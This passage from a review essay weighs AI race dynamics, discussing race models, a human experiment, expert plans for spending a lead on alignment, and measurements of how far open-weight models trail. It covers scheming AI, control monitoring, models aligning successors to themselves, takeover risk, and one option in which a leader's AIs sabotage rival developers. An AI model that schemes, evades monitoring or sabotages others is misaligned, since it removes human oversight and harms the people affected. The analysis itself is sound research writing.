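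Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) is more pessimistic still, arguing that a bigger potential catastrophe does nothing to deter a race. In Tan's model, the first developer to deploy takes almost the whole prize, and if its AI causes a catastrophe, the second developer suffers just as much. Waiting therefore doesn't protect the second developer. It would suffer the same harm from a catastrophe whether it raced or waited, so the size of that harm doesn't affect its decision.

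Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, whereas firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can expect a rival to slow down if the danger is great enough. The two results therefore differ more over whether a rival would respond to the danger than over how large the danger is.

### One careful laboratory among three

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates what one developer's restraint could achieve when its rivals are close. In its model, three equal labs divide their computing power between serving customers, capability research and safety research. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab profits by finishing early and has a better chance of winning a commercial prize if it finishes before the others. A catastrophe caused by any lab's AI ruins all three.

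Gan, an economist, set the model's inputs so that racing labs devote 50% of their computing power to capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. The last two figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Each lab races partly because it counts only a third of the danger its speed adds to the industry, and partly because it might win the prize. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

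A common rule that maximised the labs' joint profits would cut capability research to 0.06% of computing power, which is close to a pause. The race would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%. Slowing down helps because safety research continues. At the standard rate, a year of safety research reduces the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. If the labs learned nothing about safety, slowing down would raise the risk, because dangerous systems would be in use for longer at each stage.

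If only one lab slows to the coordinated pace, the other two reduce capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction from applying the same rule to all three labs. Milder restraint by one lab achieves a similar fraction of the reduction from an equivalent rule for all three.

| Capability research at the restrained lab (% of computing power) | Capability research at each rival | Risk if one lab is restrained | Risk if all three are bound | Share of the common rule's benefit |
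|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of this benefit comes from the restrained lab itself, since each lab accounts for a third of the danger when all three race. By Gan's figures, the risk would be about 61% if one lab slowed to the coordinated pace and its rivals carried on as before. The rivals' response lowers it by only four more points.

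The rivals slow down because each has a better chance of winning the prize once one lab is out of the race. Each therefore has more to lose in a catastrophe and gains proportionately less from going faster. But if the prize is small compared with what the labs earn anyway, a little restraint by one lab makes the others speed up.

Risk compensation appears here too. When Gan required every lab to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power, the labs also raised capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk still fell, but only to 54%. Faster racing might therefore offset part of the benefit of a safety agreement that leaves labs free to choose their speed, as the White House Accord signed in September 2026 does.

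Gan stresses that the inputs are illustrative, and the results are sensitive to some of them. If the initial risk of catastrophe were 25% instead of 75%, a common rule would reduce it by 21 percentage points, to 4%, instead of by 69 points. If a race at full speed took less than about 13 months, Gan could not find any strength of competition that would make the labs choose the assumed 50%.

The labs in Gan's model start level, which is the more serious limitation for studying a leader and its followers. A lab that slows down has no lead to use up, so it falls behind at once. The model also includes no foreign rivals. Its labs choose one research share for the whole race, whereas a real leader could slow down for three months and then speed up again when a rival caught up. The 27% is therefore a better guide to what might happen if Anthropic slowed down alone while OpenAI and Google raced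 than to what would happen if all three slowed down and Moonshot did not.

### Would open publication slow the race?

Gan found that complete openness would slow a race, even though open-weight models seem to speed one up by helping followers. If every lab immediately published each discovery about capabilities, all the labs would share one frontier, and none could get ahead by working faster. Each lab's research would also make every lab's AI more dangerous, so a lab could no longer ignore two-thirds of the danger it added. The labs would therefore slow to the same pace as under the common rule.

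Gan's result would apply only if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published their newest discoveries immediately. Real releases do not work like this. Gan points out that a lab keeps its head start for as long as it delays publication, and that labs can keep part of their research private. A release of weights may also reveal little about how the developer trained the model. The developers that publish weights in 2026 are mostly behind the frontier, so their releases don't take away the leaders' advantage. Gan also points out that foreign rivals can read whatever labs publish. Even if the leaders published immediately, a foreign company that used their discoveries and kept its own secret could overtake them all.

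### An experiment with human players

The models assume that developers calculate their best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race played online for money.

Each player ran a company and competed against one other player. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward by 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more points each round. Two safe players earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

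The winner might also suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback. The loser faced no such risk. Before each choice, players could see both companies' progress, earnings, accumulated risk and previous moves.

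Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions made from the second round onwards by 338 people in 172 pairs. About 44% of these people were from South Africa and 11% from Poland.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups chose unsafe development about 56% of the time. They also expected willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict unsafe choices in the race, but it did not. They added the 10% group later, and its players chose unsafe development 64% of the time. This difference was fairly small, about a third of a standard deviation, but statistically significant.

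The opponent's last move mattered more. After an opponent had chosen unsafe development, a player's odds of doing so were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the other factors included in the analysis. This would raise a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development to between 65% and 70%. The effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057) in another analysis that allowed for some pairs being generally more reckless than others. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

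The finding in the paper's title is less secure. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third (*p* = 0.048). Without an adjustment for the player's first-round choice, the effect was no longer significant (*p* = 0.113). In a simpler analysis that did not separate the previous moves, players who were ahead were instead slightly more likely to choose unsafe development, possibly because people get ahead in this game by taking risks, so habitual risk-takers tend to be in front. The researchers looked at race position only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against treating any of these associations as cause and effect.

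To interpret the results, they built a model in which players choose among four strategies: always play safe, always play unsafe, start safe and then copy the opponent, or start unsafe and then copy the opponent. When they assumed that players strongly favour strategies with higher payoffs, always playing unsafe did best at a maximum risk of 10%, starting unsafe and then copying did best at 60%, and starting safe and then copying did best at 90%. So careful players can do well if the personal risk is high enough, provided they match an opponent who is not careful.

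The experiment supports the concern that one competitor's carelessness makes others careless too. It also gives tentative support to the idea in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a follower close behind may take risks to catch up. It does not test whether people would hold back to avoid a shared disaster, because one player's setback never hurt the other. Losing players also faced no penalty for having taken risks, which may have made risk-taking from behind more attractive than it would be for a company whose AI could harm everyone, including the company.

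### Which assumptions fit a leader with followers

The models differ in their assumptions about who starts ahead and whose AI can cause a disaster, and both assumptions affect what the models imply for the situation in December 2026.

| Model | Who starts ahead | Whose AI can cause a disaster | How developers can react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The most capable team | Only the winner's | They choose once |
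| Stafford and colleagues | The state with more knowledge | That of any state that deploys | They deploy or wait in each period |
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Either firm, or neither | Only the most capable | They can change speed at any time |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Neither | Only the most capable, while it advances | They can stop once, for good |
| Gan | Nobody | Every lab's | They choose one research share for the whole race |

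*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* comes closest to modeling a leader that uses up its lead, because one firm can start ahead and both can change speed as events unfold. It assumes that only the most capable AI in existence is dangerous, so a follower's model adds no danger until it takes the lead. That assumption fits the relative view better than the threshold view, which holds that any AI past a fixed level is dangerous. On the threshold view, every developer adds to the risk, as in Gan's model.

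Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety knowledge advances by itself and protects both firms equally, which favors the case for restraint. In reality, a follower that ignored the leader's research would still arrive three months later, but with no better protection than before, unless containment had improved in the meantime.

Pacing also requires the follower to stop once it has caught up, which it will do only if it believes in the danger and trusts the leader to stop too. A Chinese developer would find it hard to verify that the leading American companies had stopped, because they have models they have not released. The leaders can at least examine an open-weight model once it is public, though not the one its developer is training next. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but governments may care more about power than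 about the profits in their mathematical model.

These models treat the leader as a single developer, or have no leader at all. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google paused together, they would have the three-month lead of the example, which under the timing rule is enough to deal with 1.5 months of excess capability when *g* is 0.5. A company that paused alone with a sixteen-day lead could deal with only eight days of excess capability. Nobody has measured *g* or *D*. If safety research is slower than half the speed of capability research, or the leading AI systems are already several months past the point at which their developers can make them safe, even a joint pause would end before safety caught up, unless the followers paused too.

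## Expert estimates and scenarios of what a lead buys

Nobody has measured how much safer a developer could make its AI in three months or a year, so the estimates are judgements. Most come from researchers and forecasters who have planned how a leading company should use its lead. They broadly agree that the company should develop AI until its models could take over AI research, then stop making them more capable. It should use its lead to study these models and make them trustworthy, and then have them help align their successors.

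### Where to stop and how to use the pause

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and Thomas Larsen drafted one detailed plan in 2026, which *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises. They assume that a responsible company leads by 1 to 12 months and would accept a delay of several months to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. The plan would also suit a US government that wanted to regulate AI as strictly as it could without losing to China.

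The company first prepares, until AI speeds up the work of AI researchers about threefold, because weaker models are neither very dangerous nor very useful for safety research. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* uses the same threshold in its advice to an imaginary developer called Magma. Until then, Magma should increase its AI's capabilities aggressively and spend most of its safety budget on warning people about the risks, preparing to use AI for safety research, and building security strong enough to prevent theft of its models.

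After that point, scheming becomes a serious concern, but the models also become very helpful. Greenblatt and Larsen would have the company keep going, relying on "control", meaning monitoring and restrictions that should prevent disaster even if a model is scheming. It would pause once its models could automate both AI research and safety research, provided they could be trusted with the work. If it stopped earlier, it would have weaker AI assistants, and the models it studied would be less like the ones it feared. This plan depends on control keeping the risk before the pause fairly low compared with the risk from stronger models.

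The pause uses up most of the lead. When the models seem trustworthy, the company hands them virtually all the work of building their successors, along with strategic decisions and the handling of outside threats. These AIs then need some of the lead to remain, or they will have to cut corners to stay ahead.

Greenblatt and Larsen think a company could pause earlier if it has an unusually long lead or might be unable to control smarter models. With a lead of only 1 to 12 months, though, they think it is probably safer overall to accept some early risk of losing control, because this leaves more time to make the eventual handover safe. If security is so poor that Chinese progress comes mostly from leaked American models and algorithms, the leader gives up almost nothing by slowing down early. American companies might then do best to advance only as fast as China would have without the leaks.

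All of this depends on whether the models that do the research can be trusted. *What's the short timeline plan?* lists among its requirements that the first AI to significantly speed up alignment research must not be scheming successfully. Otherwise, the company would use its lead to have a scheming model design the methods for detecting scheming.

Greenblatt and Larsen think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of their plan, because a lead of a few months is too short to ensure safety. They also expect real companies to act less sensibly than the plan calls for, racing past its stopping point and then gradually losing control of the research as their staff become too slow to follow it.

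### The followers after the pause

A leader that completes this plan has trustworthy AI and a careless follower close behind. Greenblatt and Larsen describe four ways the leader's AIs might then prevent the follower from building a misaligned superintelligence. These AIs could give the follower an alignment method, stay permanently ahead of it, persuade governments to regulate it, or sabotage it.

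Sharing the method is the least aggressive of these, but it works only if the safety tax is low. If the tax stays high, a follower that is racing hard will probably ignore the method and produce a rogue AI. The leader might also lose its lead, since only it would bear the tax. The months of research therefore have to lower the safety tax as well as make alignment possible, unless the leader can stop the follower or stay ahead of it.

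Greenblatt and Larsen also consider a more radical option they call self-immolation, in which the leader stops increasing capability, lets others overtake it, and puts everything into safety research that it can give to whoever ends up in front. This would show governments and rivals that its fears were sincere. One objection is that a careless company might not use the research, but Greenblatt and Larsen warn that a leader has selfish reasons to believe this. They doubt that any chief executive would agree to be overtaken, but think it quite plausible that self-immolation will look like the right choice in hindsight.

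### How much time each plan gains

Greenblatt's 2025 post labeled with letters several plans that differ in how much governments and companies are willing to do about misalignment. The AI Futures Project uses similar letters in *AI 2040: Plan A*, its 2026 scenario of how the world could delay superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who heads the group, explained the letters in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

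| Plan | What the United States does | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| D | Lets its companies race | None |
| C | Slows its companies as far as it can while staying ahead of China | A few months |
| B | Does the same, and also tries to hold back Chinese AI, perhaps by sabotage | More than a few months, if the sabotage works |
| A | Makes a deal with China that each side can verify | About ten years |
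| S | Seeks an agreement to shut development down | As long as the agreement holds |

Spending the lead is Plan C. Kokotajlo thinks AI developers would more likely than not lose control of their AI if they keep racing. He still sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A, and his group gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening. Gan reports that Greenblatt puts the risk at 75% for a race with almost no safety effort. These figures suggest that a decade would help enormously, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes in the first few months.

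The blogger thezvi writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), shows a version of Plan C. The scenario has two endings. In the one the group expected, the race continues and everyone dies. In the other, the leading developer drastically changes course at a crucial moment, and humanity survives. The US government helps by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry, to intervene in the supply of computing power.

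As thezvi points out, the second ending was made to turn out well to show that survival was possible, not that a company in the same position should expect to be so lucky. The contrast between the endings is therefore not evidence that a late slowdown would succeed.

### From 75% to 40%

*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, gives a more specific estimate and proposes ways for the American government to slow the country's AI companies. Its example covers the period from the full automation of coding to the arrival of AI that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task. In its example, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover. With a system of "safety cases", the risk falls to about 40% and the United States stays ahead of China. The group offers the numbers "for the sake of example"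 and is very unsure how difficult alignment will be.

A safety case is a developer's argument, with evidence, that its plans are safe enough. Under the proposal, several outside assessors would have the same access as a company's employees. Each would estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period would cause a catastrophe, and the government would require the average to stay below a limit. A company near the limit could slow down, but it could also monitor its models more closely, keep their reasoning readable, or withdraw a model that had tried to align its successor to itself. The fall from 75% to 40% is therefore due to such measures as well as extra time.

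The group converts the 40% into an average risk of roughly 1% per month for each of three leading companies. By comparison, American aviation rules allow one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. At 1% a month each, the three companies would reach a combined risk of 40% after about 17 months, roughly the length of the race at full speed. If the slowdown stretched the race to 30 months, the same monthly risk would add up to 60%. Keeping the total at 40% would require an average of about 0.6% per company per month.

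The American lead would provide the time for this slowdown. The AI Futures Project estimates that lead at four to eight months. But it thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers rely on American models and discoveries.

The example can be turned into a rough estimate of what shorter leads are worth. Assume that the safety-case system uses the whole year, and that each month cuts the remaining danger by the same proportion. After *m* months of lead spent on safety, the risk is

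Risk = 1 − exp(−1.39 × 0.92<sup>*m*</sup>)

where 1.39 is the total hazard that corresponds to a 75% risk. This gives 66% for three months, 57% for six and 40% for twelve, so each month removes about three percentage points. A company that slowed down alone with a sixteen-day lead would remove between one and two points. The formula covers only the danger from the American companies' own AI and says nothing about a Chinese model that reaches the same level later.

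The AI Futures Project would rather save the extra months for late in the process, when progress is fastest and most dangerous and the AIs can contribute more to alignment research. One of its simpler proposals would make companies devote 70% of their computing power to outside customers and 25% to published safety research. This would slow progress throughout. A drawback is that most of the extra time would come early, while models were still comparatively weak.

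Another proposal would allow companies to use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would have little effect at first and more as AI became better at research. It would also delay any opportunity for a model capable of sabotaging its successors to do so.

Slowing down late has its own risks. By the time everyone agrees that AI has automated coding, it may have passed more dangerous milestones, or the government may have changed its mind. A leader with poor security might also prefer to spend more time at lower capability levels, where rivals have less to steal, while it strengthens its defences. The safety-case system could in principle schedule the slowdown for when it is most useful, but it would depend on good assessors, and companies would press them to find their AI safe. A limit on near-term risk also gives a company little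 reason to do the long-term alignment research that the next stage depends on.

### How independent are the estimates?

Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project both arrive at 75% for a reckless race, but their estimates are not independent. Greenblatt helped produce *AI 2040*, and Greenblatt and the project share many assumptions about how quickly AI will improve itself. Gan's race model took the 75% and 40% as inputs, so its results cannot confirm them. Greenblatt has a good forecasting record, having come second among 413 entrants in a 2025 contest on AI progress, according to thezvi. But nobody has a record of predicting whether a superintelligence would turn on its makers, which is a different skill from predicting next year's AI.

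The writer Timothy B. Lee, whose reaction thezvi quotes, found *AI 2040* so implausible that he hardly knew where to start. He thinks the main disagreement is over whether a superintelligence would be close to all-powerful. Andy Masley, who reviewed a draft, was undecided about the scenario's assumptions but found it surprisingly hard to fault the conclusions drawn from them. A reader who doubts that AI can rapidly improve itself, or that alignment is hard, therefore has little reason to accept the 75%, even if the group worked out the consequences carefully.

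Other estimates of the danger are much lower. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median answers of 5–10%, and a 25% estimate from the forecasting group Samotsvety for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. These estimates include futures in which AI develops slowly, whereas the 75% applies to a race at full speed, so they don't directly contradict it. But the benefit of a lead depends greatly on the starting risk. If the risk at full speed were 25%, a safety-case system that reduced the hazard in the same proportion would lower the risk to 10%, a reduction of 15 percentage points instead of 35.

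A separate expert panel, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, also linked danger to speed. Its median expert attributed about 67% of all global catastrophic risk to AI if AI progressed rapidly, and about 30% if it progressed slowly. These are shares of total risk, not probabilities of disaster. They also compare generally fast progress with generally slow progress, a much larger difference than one company stopping for three months would make. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction would not by itself slow the training of the next model.

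### Are a few months enough?

Kokotajlo supports slowing down but thinks three months is nowhere near enough to solve alignment. He told 80,000 Hours that the work will probably take more than a year, and that even a decade might be too short if only humans did it. One reason is that a scheming AI would hide its faults, so a company could not rely on tests to find them.

Kokotajlo also expects delays to accumulate on the way to superintelligence. Developers may change their basic methods several times, and each new method may involve many training runs. If they have to stop and redo work at several of these stages, a three-month lead will not last. Some safety measures will take time even when everything goes well, such as a safer but slower training method.

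The usual reply is that a company that pauses when its AI can do research will have an enormous workforce of AI researchers, who at a hundred times human speed could do 25 years of thinking in three months. Kokotajlo accepts part of this argument. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AIs, each as good as a human researcher and a hundred times as fast, could solve alignment in a few years, but Plan C allows far less time than that.

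How much AI labour helps also depends on how much of the work it can take over. Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to limit the pace at the level where they would pause. If the AIs might be scheming, people have to check their results before relying on them, so using smarter AIs would only lengthen the wait for humans to catch up.

Suppose that people must do a fifth of the research at their normal speed, and AI does the rest ten times as fast. Research then goes about 3.6 times as fast overall, so a three-month pause allows almost 11 months of research at the normal pace. Making the AI a hundred times as fast raises this only to about 14 months, because the checking done by people then takes up nearly all the time. The company could let AIs do the checking too, but it would first need good evidence that they were trustworthy, and it is using the pause to get that evidence.

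Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of superintelligence, predicts in comments reproduced by thezvi that people using extra AI labour to work on alignment will probably converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would be that no method resembling today's can safely produce superintelligence, and that people would be unlikely to accept it. Soares was discussing Plan A, which allows ten years, so his objection applies at least as strongly to a pause of a few months. He still thinks Plan A might do some good, because the attempt could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut development down.

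## How far followers trail: the measurements

Anyone can test an open-weight model and compare its scores with those of older closed models, so researchers can estimate how far followers trail. Their estimates for 2026 range from two to ten months, and much of the spread comes from differences in method. A harder problem is that most estimates measure how far behind a follower has been, whereas a leader planning a pause needs to know how long the follower will take to catch up.

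### Counting back from a release

Raschka uses an index from Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. The first closed model on public sale to reach that level, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had done so at the start of September, so Kimi trailed by 64 days at release.

By 3 December, 29 days later, the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed. Kimi still scored 337, a level Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. This kind of lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, and then it drops suddenly. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December and 177 days behind two days later.

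Two published lags can differ just because one follower released a model more recently than the other. Suppose Moonshot releases a new model every 90 days, and each is 64 days behind the leader at release. The lag would grow to about five months just before the next release, and average about three and a half. Someone could truthfully describe Moonshot as two, three and a half or five months behind.

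In Raschka's data, the lag at release has neither steadily grown nor steadily shrunk. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

### Other estimates

Because the gap between open-weight and closed models rises and falls, Epoch AI averages it. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The gap averaged four months. In an earlier Epoch AI study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, the average was three months.

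Lags in cybersecurity tend to be longer. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute reports tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models that were four months older. In longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The institute had found lags of six to ten months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

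In October, Barry examined its successor, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The model scored 160 on a version of Epoch's index built from cybersecurity tests. According to Mantell and Stewart, this placed it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

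Another approach is to set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measure the time from when the first closed model crosses each threshold to when the first open-weight model does. Across 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026, this method gave lags of roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers are not supposed to see.

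| Measure | Date | What the models did | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 4 November 2026 | General index | 2 |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro a month later | 3 December 2026 | General index | 3 |
| Epoch AI, daily average | January–May 2026 | General index | 4 |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 at release | June 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 at release | June 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 |
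| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Barry, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | 6–7 |
| Score thresholds | First half of 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| Score thresholds | First half of 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 |

These figures are all for the best open-weight models, which need large computers. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year. This lag is longer than the one for the best open-weight models, and it matters for containment because defenders could not find copies of such a small model by watching large data centres.

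### Why the estimates disagree

The date of measurement explains part of the long lag in cybersecurity. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) already discussed GLM-5.3 on 21 August, so at least eight weeks of the lag as of October had built up after the model came out. If counted only to late August, the lag would be four to five and a half months, which is closer to AISI's result for short tasks.

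The measured lag also depends on how strictly researchers define catching up. An index score is an estimate, so Epoch AI recalculated its index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If it had required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag would have been six months instead of four.

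The measurements leave a lot of room for disagreement about how far a given model trails. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). But its plausible range of 148 to 159 also included the score of GPT-5.4 (156), which was only six weeks older than Kimi. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) treated GLM-5.3 as comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview five months after Mythos Preview was announced, but Epoch's cybersecurity index put GLM-5.3 five points lower.

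Measurements of the lag also start from different dates. Suppose the best closed model comes out in August, nothing better appears until November, and an open-weight model matches the August model in February. Raschka would count from August, when a closed model first reached that level, and get six months. Epoch AI would count from November, when the August model stopped being the best available, and get three months.

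The threshold method tends to give longer lags because a strong new open-weight model may cross several thresholds at once, including some that closed models crossed long before, and each crossing counts as a separate measurement. Kimi K2.5 crossed one threshold about ten months after a closed model had, although it was less than ten months behind the frontier.

The lag on private benchmarks is almost twice as long as on public ones, and none of this explains why. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers train harder for the public tests. Cloutier and colleagues point out that a developer can easily do this by building many practice tasks that closely resemble the test, which raises a model's score more than its ability. If they are right, the private results are more accurate, and followers trail by more than the general indexes suggest. Some of the private gap may be a measurement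 error, though. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and faults in the hosting can lower the scores.

### How long a follower still needs

A backward lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. A forward lag is the time until the follower reaches the leader's present level, and only this is time the leader can spend. A leader that stops today has until the follower covers the distance that separates them now, at whatever speed the follower moves:

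Forward lag = backward lag × (leader's past pace ÷ follower's future pace)

The lags are equal only if the follower covers the distance as fast as the leader did. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on Raschka's index, 368, which was 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best closed models had gained roughly those 31 points in the previous 93 days. In the 84 days before that, between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, they had gained only about 14. At the leaders' recent pace, Moonshot would reach 368 in about three months, in early March 2027. At their slower summer pace, it would take about six months, until early June. These figures are rough because the open-weight models may not have matched the Claude models exactly.

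A follower's lag can be measured only after it catches up, so the measurements come from past cases. Cloutier and colleagues divided the history of language models into three periods and measured how long open-weight models took to match a leading closed model from the start of each period. In the first, Llama 3.1 405B caught up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, after more than a year. In the second, which began when models that reason step by step appeared, a DeepSeek model took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview. In the current period, which they date from the first reliable agents, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2.

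Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time followers take to catch up roughly halves with each period. If that continued, the next breakthrough would give its developer a lead of only two or three months. But they had only three periods to compare, and they chose where each one began and which benchmarks to use. Epoch's average lag rose slightly over a similar time, from three months to four, so it is not clear that followers are getting closer in general.

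Cloutier and colleagues think the gap moves in cycles, in which one company jumps ahead with a new method and the others then work out how it did so. If so, the timing would matter even if the halving does not continue. A leader's head start would be longest just after its own breakthrough, when an average lag would understate it, and much shorter late in the cycle, when rivals have already copied the method.

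All these followers were also chasing leaders that kept releasing better models, so their times may not apply to a leader that stops.

### Why a percentage gap is not a lag

Comparing scores can give a very different impression from comparing dates. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* cited Stanford University's AI Index as suggesting that Chinese models had largely erased the American lead in quality. It also quoted an estimate by David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, that the United States was six to nine months ahead. Both claims can be true because a small difference in score can take a long time to close.

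Percentage gaps are especially misleading. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 8% below the leader on Raschka's index and was three months behind, while GLM-5.3 scored only 6% below the leaders on Epoch's cybersecurity index but was six to seven months behind. The percentage depends on where the scale has its zero, and on an index like Epoch's the zero is arbitrary. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 126, just 16% below GPT-5's 150, but GPT-5 came 29 months later, and AI changed greatly in that time.

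Tests with a maximum score can also understate the leader's advantage. If the leader gets 98% of the answers right and the follower 95%, the gap is three points even if the leader is much stronger, because the test has almost no questions hard enough to separate them.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability works like degrees Celsius, where one more unit always means the same increase. On Epoch AI's index, for example, OpenAI's o3 scored 144 in the version used in October 2025 and 147 in the version from May 2026, while GPT-5 scored 150 in both. The gap between the two models therefore shrank from six points to three. A backward lag partly avoids this problem because it only requires knowing which models are at least as good as the follower's. The forward lags calculated above for Kimi do not, because they assume that 31 points represent the same amount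 of progress anywhere on the scale.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public comparisons count from a model's release, which may be months after it finished training. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If Claude Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, as they suppose, Anthropic had it for 114 days before releasing Fable 5, the version with added safeguards. On that assumption, Ergo reached Fable 5's level 289 days after Anthropic did, rather than the 175 days counted from Fable 5's release. Amazon may also have held Ergo back for a while, which would make the gap shorter than 289 days.

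Recent catch-up times could look shorter than they were if leading companies now delay releases for safety testing longer than Chinese companies do. Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays are not new, and that GPT-4's was longer than the one they estimate for Mythos.

Followers may also have better models than they have released. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that the Chinese quite possibly have very good AI in private. If so, a leader that relied on public scores to justify a three-month pause might find that a rival had already caught up.

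### Long tasks

Most benchmarks consist of fairly short problems with answers that a computer can check. A scheming AI would have to follow a plan for much longer, so long tasks are a better guide to how far followers trail in the abilities required for scheming. Followers seem to do worse on these longer tasks.

One of AISI's simulated attacks, called The Last Ones, requires a model to get through a corporate network of about 20 computers in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which was five months behind on the short tasks, did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was never at the frontier of hacking ability.

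AISI considers this weaker evidence than the results on short tasks because it has only a few simulated attacks. It also cannot tell whether the models stalled because they lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because they could not sustain a long plan. The second explanation would be more reassuring about scheming, since it would affect anything the model tried to do over many steps.

Open-weight models also seem to trail in ordinary office work. Researchers at Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and writing short research articles. Mantell and Stewart report that the leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks like data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with those. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 might beat Claude Fable 5 on their chosen benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable for their daily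 work, partly because Anthropic had built better software around its model.

Neither comparison gives a lag in months, but together with AISI's results they suggest that Kimi's three-month lag on a general index understates the lag on the sustained, independent work that a schemer would have to do.

### When the leader speeds up

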